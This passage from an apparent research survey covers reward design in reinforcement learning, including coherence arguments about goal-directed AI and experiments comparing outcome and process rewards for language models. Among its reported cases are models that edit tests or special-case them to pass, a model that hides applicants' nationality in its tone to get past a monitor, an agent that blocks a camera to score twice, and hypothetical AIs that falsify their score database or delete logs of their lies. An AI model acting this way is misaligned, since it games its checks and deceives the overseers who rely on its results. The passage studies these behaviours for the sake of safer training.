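The Mayer version takes both the running total and the water level from the final state. The Lagrange version spreads the value of the leftover water over the year, adding 2 points for each unit gained in a quarter and subtracting 2 for each unit lost. As in potential shaping, these changes add up to the value of the final water minus the value of the starting water, so each Lagrange total is lower by 10, the value of the water the town started with. The plans rank in the same order in every form.

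A conversion like this lets a result about one form carry over to the others. For example, the minimum principle gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy. In the lecture slides *Mayer Cost Functional*, Cliff starts with this principle for problems in Lagrange form. To find how the conditions change when the cost also depends on the final state, Cliff converts the new problem into a Lagrange problem by adding components to both the state and the control.

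### Turning other objectives into sums

Memory also makes it possible to turn objectives that are not sums into sums. Nägele and colleagues set the new reward for each step to the change in the original objective, f, when the latest reward r_t joins the earlier ones:

new reward = f(r_0, ..., r_t) − f(r_0, ..., r_(t−1))

The state stores whatever the agent needs to calculate each quarter's contribution to the total. Under the worst-quarter rule, that is the lowest score so far. The first quarter counts in full. A later quarter that sets a new low subtracts the drop from the previous low, and any other later quarter adds 0. Steady receives 6, 0, 0, 0; Sacrifice receives 1, 0, 0, 0; and Spend-down receives 9, 0, −1, −6. The totals are 6, 1 and 2, the same as their worst-quarter scores.

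Nägele and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the expected total of the new rewards equals the expected value of the original objective. The conversion therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then work on the larger state without modification.

A preference that two districts share the water cuts can also be expressed as an ordinary reward. If the state records which district lost water in week one, the AI can get a point for cutting off the other district in week two.

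### How much the agent has to remember

Including the full record in the state can make learning harder. If the town's model has 100 states and 5 actions, each quarter adds one of 500 state-action combinations to the record, so a full year's record can take 62.5 billion values. An agent that had to learn what to do in each case separately would almost never see the same case twice.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows how to avoid this exponential growth when an agent serves several objectives with different discount factors. The agent has to change the objectives' relative weights over time, because those with higher discount factors lose weight more slowly. It can do so by storing one number per objective instead of the whole history.

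A running total also takes few values, at most 41 in a year if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an agent can often ignore how the total arose. For any policy that uses the whole history, there is another that uses only the present state and the total, and reaches each combination of the two with the same probability. In each combination, it takes each action with the original policy's average probability across the histories that led there. So if an objective depends only on the probabilities of these combinations, the agent can score just as well without the rest of the history, even if the objective gives unlikely disasters extra weight, as people tend to do.

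Other objectives require the agent to remember more. In their experiments, Nägele and colleagues measure investment performance with the Sharpe ratio, for which they store the average return, the average squared return and the number of returns so far. For some objectives, the agent may have to store every past reward, so its memory grows with the length of the path. Nägele and colleagues give a condition for when a memory of fixed size is enough, but concede that it can be hard to check.

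A designer can also accept an approximation. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) considers teams of agents rewarded for the set of places they visit, with diminishing returns. If the agents remember only their last m steps, the best policy for the shortened objective scores at least 1 − c_m times the best possible score, where c_m measures how much earlier visits could matter. With c_m at 0.1, the loss is at most 10 percent. The approximation is poor when old events matter a lot. For example, if the town tolerates one bad quarter a year, an AI that has forgotten a bad spring may treat a bad autumn as the first bad quarter of the year.

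### An agent that cannot see its record

If the objective is a sum, the agent can ignore the record z when it decides what to do. The final total will be z plus whatever the agent earns later, and nothing it does now can change z. With most other objectives, the agent has to see the record to act well.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose state includes its past rewards still needs to receive rewards after training ends. They describe an agent with two objectives whose score is the lower of its two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one objective at random, and in the second step the agent chooses which objective gets another 4. An agent that knows the first result gives the second 4 points to the other objective and always scores 4. An agent that doesn't know picks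 the wrong objective half the time, ending with totals of 8 and 0 and a score of 0. Its average score is therefore 2.

This matters for robots because engineers often calculate rewards in training with thermal cameras, motion capture and other equipment that the robot won't have once deployed. A robot that maximises a sum can manage without this equipment, since a fixed policy no longer needs rewards, but a robot with an objective like the one above can't keep following its policy without it. Similarly, a water AI trained on the worst-quarter rule would need the town to keep surveying residents for as long as it ran.

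A model that predicts the missing rewards only partly helps. In the example, it would predict the average first result, 2 points for each objective, which doesn't show which objective is behind. Vamplew and Foale then add a safer first action that leads to totals of 3 and 3. An agent that can see its rewards should still take the gamble and score 4, but one that can't should take the safer action and score 3. Two agents with the same objective can therefore need different policies if only one can observe its past. For this reason, Vamplew and Foale recommend using the predicted rewards during training if the real ones won't be available later.

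### A record the agent can change

In the mathematics, z changes only by the rule z_(t+1) = z_t + r(s_(t+1)), but a total stored in a computer file can be changed in other ways. If the council reads the year's total from a database that the AI can edit, the AI can follow any plan, even one that causes nine months of thirst, and still get the highest possible score by entering 40 on the last day. Similarly, an AI that can edit the log of its statements could lie all year and delete the evidence in December.

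Such an agent's objective is now about the contents of a file instead of the path of states. The conversion preserves the original objective only while the record stays accurate. The town can help keep it accurate by giving copies to an independent body or using a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. These security measures can fail, and writing z into a formula does not provide them.

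### Paying to go round in circles

If a state can hold any record, any behaviour can be optimal under some objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 in response to a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will do worse by its own standards in some situation. A highly capable AI should avoid mistakes that people could notice, so it should look like it is maximising expected utility. Many people concluded that such an AI would pursue goals, which would be dangerous if they were the wrong ones.

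*Consequentialism & corrigibility* takes the standard illustration from Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and a third to get back to onion, ending up with the original pizza and three cents less. This looks like a mistake only if we assume the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who has no preference about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, and thinks that is well worth three cents.

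The first customer is back in the same state because the state contains only a pizza and some money. If it also records the swaps, "onion after no swaps" and "onion after three swaps" are different states, and the customer has not gone in a circle. A reply in the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* acknowledges that arguments of this kind work only if the states are coarse enough that past trades don't affect whether the person wants the next one, which is a substantial assumption.

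Shah's general construction takes any policy and defines a utility function over histories, h, and actions, a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns a 1 at every step, and no alternative can do better. If a task can end early, the utility must stay 0 after any departure from the policy. Otherwise, the agent might depart once to keep the task going and collect more 1s.

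The construction works even for a robot that only twitches, which nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. Shah concludes that coherence theorems alone do not show that an AI will have goals. Shah still thinks people are likely to build AIs that pursue goals, for other reasons such as their usefulness. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complicated. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions the essay relied on.

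Yudkowsky has replied that Shah misses how the argument works in practice. Training that grades later outcomes penalizes strategies that run in circles, so it would eliminate an AI's preference for histories full of pointless trades. This is a good reason to expect trained AIs to behave coherently with respect to outcomes. But it assumes that developers train AIs for outcomes, which is the premise Shah said was missing. Given that premise, the two positions are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about how completely training for outcomes removes other preferences.

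### What coherence requires at the end

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell published a small theorem about an agent that is rewarded only for the final state. The agent always knows the current state, and each action has one certain result. Its choice can depend on the time and the current state. Any policy is optimal if all final states are equally valuable, so the theorem concerns whether a policy could be optimal when some are more valuable than others.

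Suppose the town's AI can set a valve to open, half open or closed, moving it between any two positions in one step. Its policy is always to leave the valve as it is. When the valve starts open, the AI leaves it open although it could close it, which is optimal only if ending with an open valve is worth at least as much as ending with a closed one. When the valve starts closed, the AI leaves it closed, so a closed valve must also be worth at least as much as an open one. The same reasoning applies to every pair of positions, so the policy is optimal only if all three end states have the same value.

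For the general proof, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of a state s at time t − 1 is the highest value among the states s' that the agent can reach from it in one step:

V(s, t − 1) = max V(s', t)

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, each of which leads to either Room A or Room B, and an optimal policy goes to A from the front door but to B from the side door. The first choice means V(A) is at least V(B), and the second means V(B) is at least V(A), so the two are equal. V(A) and V(B) are also the values of the final states that the policy reaches from A and B, so those final states must have equal value.

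Each reversal of this kind links two final states. If the links join all the final states, directly or through others, every final state must have the same value, so only the trivial objective fits the policy. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, and ranking the groups by the agent's choices between them gives values that make the policy optimal. The theorem identifies exactly the policies that no non-trivial end-state objective can justify, and it doesn't require a trader who exploits the agent's mistakes.

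Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy, mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. It could easily be extended to actions with random results, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure of the current state. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state. The assumption of perfect optimality matters less. If a policy comes within a small amount ε of the best, a reversal shows that the values of A and B differ by at most ε.

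The assumption of zero reward before the end is essential, because if earlier rewards can take any value, a designer can justify any policy by rewarding each of its actions enough to outweigh everything later. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field, which can take any shape if charges can go anywhere but only certain shapes in empty space. Coherence likewise restricts what an agent does in the stretches between the things it cares about directly.

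### When paths never meet

The proof depends on both doors leading to the same room. If the state records how the agent got there, "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are different final states. An agent that gets 3 extra points for walking straight ahead can then choose A from one door and B from the other without being inconsistent.

When every state contains its full history, no two states can lead to the same next state. The reversal in the proof therefore cannot happen, and every policy fits some non-trivial end-state objective. Even the policy of never touching the valve becomes reasonable, because the state can count how often the valve has moved and the objective can subtract the final count from the score.

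Between these extremes, the theorem's force depends on how much of the past the state leaves out. Suppose the state contains the reservoir level and the running total of wellbeing. A town whose wellbeing was 5 in one quarter and 7 in the next can then be in the same state as a town that had 6 in both. If the AI chooses rationing over pumping in the first town and pumping over rationing in the second, it cannot be maximising any function of the final reservoir level and wellbeing total, unless the two choices lead to equally good results. If the state records more of the past, there are more possible reasons for the AI's behaviour, and an observer has fewer ways to show that it has made a mistake.

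In the discussion of the theorem, one commenter suggested that different paths in the real world may never reach the same state either. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the exact state of every particle at the end of the year would determine whether the AI had lied in March. In principle, a preference against lying is therefore already a preference about the final state of the world, though an extremely complicated one involving details such as the speeds of air molecules. But no designer could write such an objective, and no agent could observe such a state. Descriptions that people can use ignore nearly all of this detail, so different paths often end in the same described state. Shah similarly objects that world states could rescue the argument for goals only if they were very coarse, covering only the features that people care about.

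### Preferences inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent for some agent, but denies that this means coherence has no effect on what agents do. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has ended up where they started without making a mistake. Whether an agent has made a mistake depends on what it actually prefers, and an observer can't settle that by inventing a preference that fits the behaviour.

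Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant might want exactly this sequence, or it might like agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers the owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

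Pressure towards coherence could come from the agent correcting itself, from developers correcting it, or from competition with less wasteful agents. Grace expects the corrected agent to resemble the original. If it was inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth 10 or 15 blue balls, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Since it wastes less effort working against itself, it will usually pursue its goals more effectively. Grace therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goals.

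This convincingly answers the claim that we can learn nothing from coherence arguments, but it establishes only a tendency. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument also may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. And it allows an agent to draw unusual distinctions between states. An agent that consistently values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days has no internal conflict, although its owner may object to it giving up the extra blue balls on Tuesdays.

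### What the designer still has to decide

Two people who rank every possible path in the same order have no practical disagreement, even if one of them says that only results count. Once the results include a complete log, that claim is compatible with any ranking of paths. In the town's water example, the disagreement is practical. Someone who scores the last quarter's wellbeing chooses Sacrifice, someone who scores the sum chooses Spend-down, and adding z to the state changes neither ranking. They still have to decide whether a dry March should count against a plan that ends well.

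The practical arguments also still apply after the conversion. Scoring only the result appealed to designers who could recognise success but not the steps towards it. They lose that advantage if the objective uses the final value of z, because someone has to score every quarter to keep z up to date. A bad step reward also does the same damage in either form. The boat that circled a lagoon for points would still have circled it if OpenAI had instead read its total score when the game ended.

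Some preferences can't be converted this way because they don't give each path a single score. Thornley's POST is one example. No function of the path can represent it, so no function of a final state that contains the path can either. And if nobody presses the off switch, a log of the year can't record whether the AI *would* have complied unless someone tests the switch or examines the AI.

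## Which form is easier to game: evidence from language models

Developers who train language models to fix software or search the web have to decide whether to score the finished result, the steps, or both. Their experiments show that a model can game an outcome reward by producing a result that only looks right, or a process reward by taking steps that look right without finishing the task.

### One repair scored two ways

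Suppose a model has to repair a program that gives February 28 days every year. A typical outcome reward depends only on the tests that run when the model has finished:

R_outcome = 1 if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

For a process reward, a judge gives each step t a score r_t, based on what the model had seen and done by then. The judge is usually another language model. One simple process reward adds up the scores over T steps:

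R_process = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T

The table shows four possible runs, with invented step scores between 0 and 1.

| What the model does | Steps | Outcome reward | Average step score | Total step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the leap-year rule | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Repairs it but forgets that 1900 was not a leap year, and fails one test | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
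| Keeps inspecting files and never submits a repair | 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 18 |

The genuine repair and the fake one get the same outcome reward, and both score higher than the honest near miss. The average step score ranks the fake last but the endless inspection first. Summing the step scores instead of averaging them makes the inspection's lead much larger, because each extra step adds to the total.

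### How much feedback a model needs

Early experiments mostly favoured process feedback. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that process feedback and outcome feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers on school mathematics problems, but that models needed process feedback, or a learned imitation of it, to avoid reaching right answers by faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had reward models choose among many solutions to harder problems. The one trained on steps chose a correct solution 78 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the one trained on final answers. The reward models in that comparison only picked from finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions had no chance to learn what scored well.

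Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that learning from outcome scores takes more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. They assume that the outcome score is the sum of step rewards the learner cannot see separately, and that the learner's data cover the states and actions that matter for the policies it is comparing. The result weakens one argument for scoring steps, which is that a single number at the end of a long run seems to carry little information. The factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 60-step task could need up to 3,600 times as much data. The theorem also doesn't address what happens when the score itself is wrong.

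The assumption about coverage often fails when a model learns from its own attempts. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability that all G attempts get the same reward, when each succeeds with probability p:

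p^G + (1 − p)^G

A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight attempts about 66 percent of the time. In one paper's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics dataset. After one pass of training on the data, it still failed every attempt on 39.9 percent. On a harder dataset, the share fell only from 82.9 to 78.2 percent. Step scores are attractive here because they can distinguish between failed attempts.

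### Passing the tests without doing the task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models had begun to cheat on its programming tasks. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a numerical routine, o3 found the correct answer already computed by the scoring code and returned it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, checks for this behaviour using coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. Leading models often passed, for example by editing the tests or writing special cases for them.

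A model that writes the tests for its own later work can make them easy to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve Python problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of Gemini scored for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model then wrote a program and earned points for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

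Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten isosceles triangles make ten correct tests, and a program that always answers "true" passes them all. The model's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

The reward included the judge's score for the first step as well as the outcome. But each test was correct on its own, so the judge found little to penalise. The model learned the trick because ordinary training also credits the first step with the points it makes possible later. Adding a step score therefore doesn't remove the incentive to prepare an easy success unless the judge can recognise the preparation.

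### Looking thorough without finishing

The endless inspection in the leap-year example has a close counterpart in video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to edit film trailers. The tasks were to select shots, put them in order, set the cut points, and add sound and transitions. The outcome score came from a comparison with the released trailer, a judge's assessment of the finished edit, or both. Another model judged each turn, meaning one action by the agent together with the response from its tools. Training gave turn t the advantage

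A_t = A_outcome + λ A_process,t

The outcome term compares the finished edit with other attempts at the same task. The process term, weighted by λ, compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in those attempts. When Zhao and colleagues held λ at 0.5 for all 50 training updates, the process score kept rising, but the outcome score fell after update 30. The trained model called tools about 166 times per task, compared with 52 for a model trained on the outcome alone. It ran out of budget before finishing in 44.1 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the outcome-only model.

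In another training run, they kept λ at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and used only the outcome reward from then on. The table compares the models on 81 tasks from six films that none of them had trained on. The overall score also includes the shot-ordering task.

| Training | Selecting shots | Setting cuts | Sound and transitions | Overall | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
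| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the model scored 0.482 at selecting shots, almost the same as the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot. Yet both uses of the process reward helped with sound and transitions, the longest of the four tasks. The untrained model averaged 87 turns on that task, and the judge rated 17 percent of them good and 36 percent bad. An outcome reward gives them all the same credit. On the other tasks the judge rated only 9 to 12 percent of turns bad, so uniform credit does less harm there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why process scores helped most on the longest task.

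Reducing the weight to zero worked well, but Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after seeing where the run with the fixed weight went wrong. To choose the timing, a developer needs an outcome score good enough to reveal the decline. The remedy is therefore hardest to use on tasks whose results are hard to judge, which is where process rewards seem most necessary.

A judge's biases can also affect training less visibly. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained three models to work in sequence on data-science tasks, preparing the data, fitting a statistical model and making predictions. A "coach" model scored every action from 0 to 10, and could trace a missing file to the model that should have saved it. By the middle of training, the team's success rate had risen by 16.7 percentage points. Success on classification tasks, which involve sorting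 items into categories, then fell from 56.2 percent back to its initial 43.8 percent. On regression tasks, which involve predicting a number, success stayed at 87.5 percent and the predictions became more accurate.

The coach had been scoring regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this bias. The evidence is thin, because the evaluation used only six tasks and the agents could not choose which type they got. A simpler possibility is that training compared scores across all tasks, so actions on regression tasks scored above average and training reinforced them more. Either way, an unintended bias in the step scores changed what the team was good at.

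More generally, scoring a model's written reasoning can teach the model to make the reasoning look good.

### Giving correctness priority

Several methods from 2026 keep the step scores but limit how much they can override the outcome. One of them, Agrawal, Liu and Huang's VeriGate, trains on correctness alone when some of the model's attempts at a problem are right and others wrong. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, and then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt.

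To see what the switch prevents, Agrawal and colleagues also trained a model with only the product of its step scores as the reward, and none for correctness. On hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while correctness stayed almost flat. The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, solved 31 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71 percent after training on correctness and 72 percent with VeriGate. The process judge used in training gave its answers to the hard problems an average of 0.51, but a second judge not used in training gave them 0.03, so the model had largely learned to satisfy one particular judge. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

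VeriGate's gains over training on correctness were modest. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 24.8 to 27.8 percent for the small model, mostly because of one benchmark, and from 42.0 to 43.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The switch also turns on the step scores for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that such scores match correctness least well. If the model games the judge on a problem it never solves, the correctness reward cannot correct that behavior.

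Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use both scores on every run but guarantee that passing the tests counts for more. Their aim is to distinguish a direct repair from one that reaches the same result after pages of repeated checks, since a reward for passing the tests treats the two alike. For each software problem, one model writes a rubric listing which files the repair should involve, what kind of change it should make and how many steps are reasonable. Another model scores the finished run against the rubric, giving a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is

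(1 − m) s if the program fails any test

m + (1 − m) s if it passes them all

where m is between 0.5 and 1. Every passing run gets at least m, and every failing run gets at most 1 − m. With m = 0.7, and the average step scores from the leap-year table standing in for s, the genuine repair gets 0.94 and the endless inspection only 0.27. The inspection no longer pays. But the fake repair gets 0.82 and the honest near miss gets 0.21, and no rubric score could reverse their order. The formula protects against gaming the process by giving more authority to the tests, so its ranking is wrong whenever the tests are.

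Han and colleagues tested the method on 500 real software problems. A small model trained with it solved 38.9 percent of them, compared with 36.2 percent when trained on the tests alone. A larger model solved 63.5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent. Both models also wrote about 10 percent less text per problem. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the repair passes the tests, so the results do not show whether the models faked fewer repairs.

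A third approach scores steps for good checking habits. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent using a rubric score for how well it verifies its own work throughout a run. This score provides feedback where the outcome reward gives none. The agent solved 69.7 percent of the same 500 problems, and 73.0 percent when a separate model chose among several candidate solutions. It also had a newer base model and a large collection of example runs to learn from, so these results do not isolate the effect of the process reward. A reward for verification directly encourages the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues' model overdid, so it is important that the outcome still counts.

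### Rewarding gains in the answer

Another way to keep step scores in line with the outcome is to calculate them from the same measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, train a model to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. After each search, the model also has to answer the question from the evidence it has so far. The score q_t for this provisional answer measures how closely its words match the correct answer. The reward for search t is the improvement:

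r_t = α(q_t − q_(t−1))

where α sets the weight of the search rewards. As in potential shaping, everything but the ends cancels in the sum:

r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T = α(q_T − q_0)

In one of their examples, the model has to find the birthday of the director of the film *The Opposite of Sex*. Before searching, it guesses a date in April 1962 and scores 0.333 for the partial match. The first search identifies the director as Don Roos, and the model's next guess, with the right day but the wrong year, scores 0.667. The second search finds the date of birth and brings the score to 1. With α at 0.5, each search earns about 0.17, so together they earn half of the improvement from 0.333 to 1. Going back and forth earns nothing, as with the bicycle under potential shaping.

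The model also gets the usual reward for its final answer, so its total reward is that answer's score plus α(q_T − q_0). The q_T term could change the ranking, but if q_T equals the final answer's score, it only adds weight to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues expect the two to be close when the last state contains enough evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Their experiments show that the method depends heavily on measuring q_t well. They train the model on its provisional answers as well as its searches, so that it gets better at judging what the evidence supports. The full method averaged 50.0 out of 100 on five sets of questions, against 45.9 for the best rival method. Removing the search rewards lowered its scores on three of these sets by 1 to 3 points. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the provisional answers, and the model was not trained on them, the search rewards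 did not reliably help. On two of the three sets, the model scored lower than one trained without search rewards or provisional answers.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a model they trained only to search. When asked what the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used for, it found that the hall had been a reception room and answered correctly. Its provisional answers were all wrong, and the last was a population figure copied from an example in its instructions. Every q_t was zero, so the differences between them gave no credit to the search that found the answer.

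Telescoping doesn't protect against a faulty check of the answer. If the check accepts a wrong answer, the model earns reward for each step towards that answer and for the answer itself.

### Approving each step before the results are known

The method that gives *MONA* its title, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, takes the opposite approach and separates the reward for a step from its results. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_t that maximises

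r(s_t, a_t) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA favours the action that maximises

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the overseer can look far ahead. The agent can still carry out long plans as long as the overseer sees the point of each step.

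An agent whose objective was total approval over a whole run could get stuck in an instrumental state, as Marklund and colleagues' agent did. MONA avoids this by using the overseer's judgement only to compare the actions available at one moment.

In the task where the model writes its own tests, Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores to train with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning, except that under MONA, points from the second step did not count towards the first. Writing easy tests therefore brought no extra reward. The MONA model's measured reward was lower than that of the ordinary model, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

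Their second experiment used invented loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version whether to grant the loan. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. Models trained by both methods avoided the penalty almost completely, averaging less than 0.002 out of 1. But the model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

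When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, that model's performance fell sharply, because it had been conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one case, it summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances sceptically. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

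Farquhar and colleagues describe this as learning to evade a monitor. But in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden communication between steps, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused it.

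In a third experiment, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, scoring twice. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the training counted. The agent learned to score twice when trained with a long horizon, but pushed in a single box as intended when trained with MONA, which optimizes one step at a time. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

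A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected bidders in a series of auctions to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning, taking turns to win at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of signalling to each other but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Training with a long horizon creates an incentive for multi-step hacks, but whether a model learns one also depends on the details of the training.

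### What MONA gives up

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't optimise the total. This can be an advantage when the reward is wrong, as in the task with self-written tests, but it can mean losing the best solutions when the reward is right. For example, a human overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's 37th move, which looked like a mistake at first. The risk of losing such solutions is a strong reason to prefer an outcome reward if people can inspect the result reliably.

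How much MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from the next state, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a best policy. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the models of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

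MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. A model that recognises the leap-year tests could return the expected answers in a single edit and earn the reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which becomes difficult with very capable models. A model may also find by chance a longer hack whose steps all win approval, although training gives it no incentive to look for one.

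### When approval depends on results

An overseer who is unsure whether a step will help might want to try it first. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. The hack came back. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through tone, and the fixed copy responded to it.

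They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks useful to the overseer in advance. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task in their own way, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. If the overseer instead predicts whether the step will help the agent, the agent can use a wider range of plans, since people can often evaluate plans they couldn't have devised. Traders in a prediction market might foresee still more, but they would have their own incentives. In the loan task, they might notice the hidden signal, predict a high score and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why.

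Unlike MONA, OASES links step rewards to the outcome, rewarding a search according to the answer it actually made possible. This prevents a model from earning credit for useless activity and makes sense when the check on the outcome is reliable, so OASES is the better choice for a question with a known answer. MONA has the stronger case for an agent that can influence its own tests, because separating step rewards from the outcome prevents the agent from arranging a false success later on. That separation makes sense when the overseer can judge a step better than the final check can judge the result.

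Under both methods, the model still has an incentive to impress whoever assigns the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval for the current step, for example by making a poor plan sound convincing. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 suggest that training can teach models to act on such incentives. Their experiment did not compare outcome rewards with process rewards, so it is not evidence that either form avoids the problem.

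## Harm done on the way to a good end state

Suppose a robot has ten steps to carry a box across a room. It breaks a vase at step 2 and replaces it with an identical one at step 9. The table shows three ways to penalize the robot for the damage.

| Rule | Never breaks the vase | Breaks it, replaces it at step 9 | Breaks it, never replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the room at the end with the room at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
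| Charge 1 for every step the vase is broken | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Charge 1 for breaking it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first rule treats the replaced vase as if nothing had happened. That does no harm if nobody wanted the vase between steps 2 and 9, but someone who wanted to put flowers in it at step 5 would have had no vase to use. Similarly, people can end up in control of an AI without having remained in control throughout. Ignoring the loss of the original vase also matters if someone switches the robot off at step 5, before it replaces the vase, or if the vase was a gift and the state records only that the room contains a vase.

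Penalizing the robot for every step that something stays broken gives it a reason to repair the damage quickly, but also discourages useful disruption, such as turning off a town's water for a day to replace a pipe. A single penalty for the breakage gives the robot no reason to repair it.

### Measuring lost options

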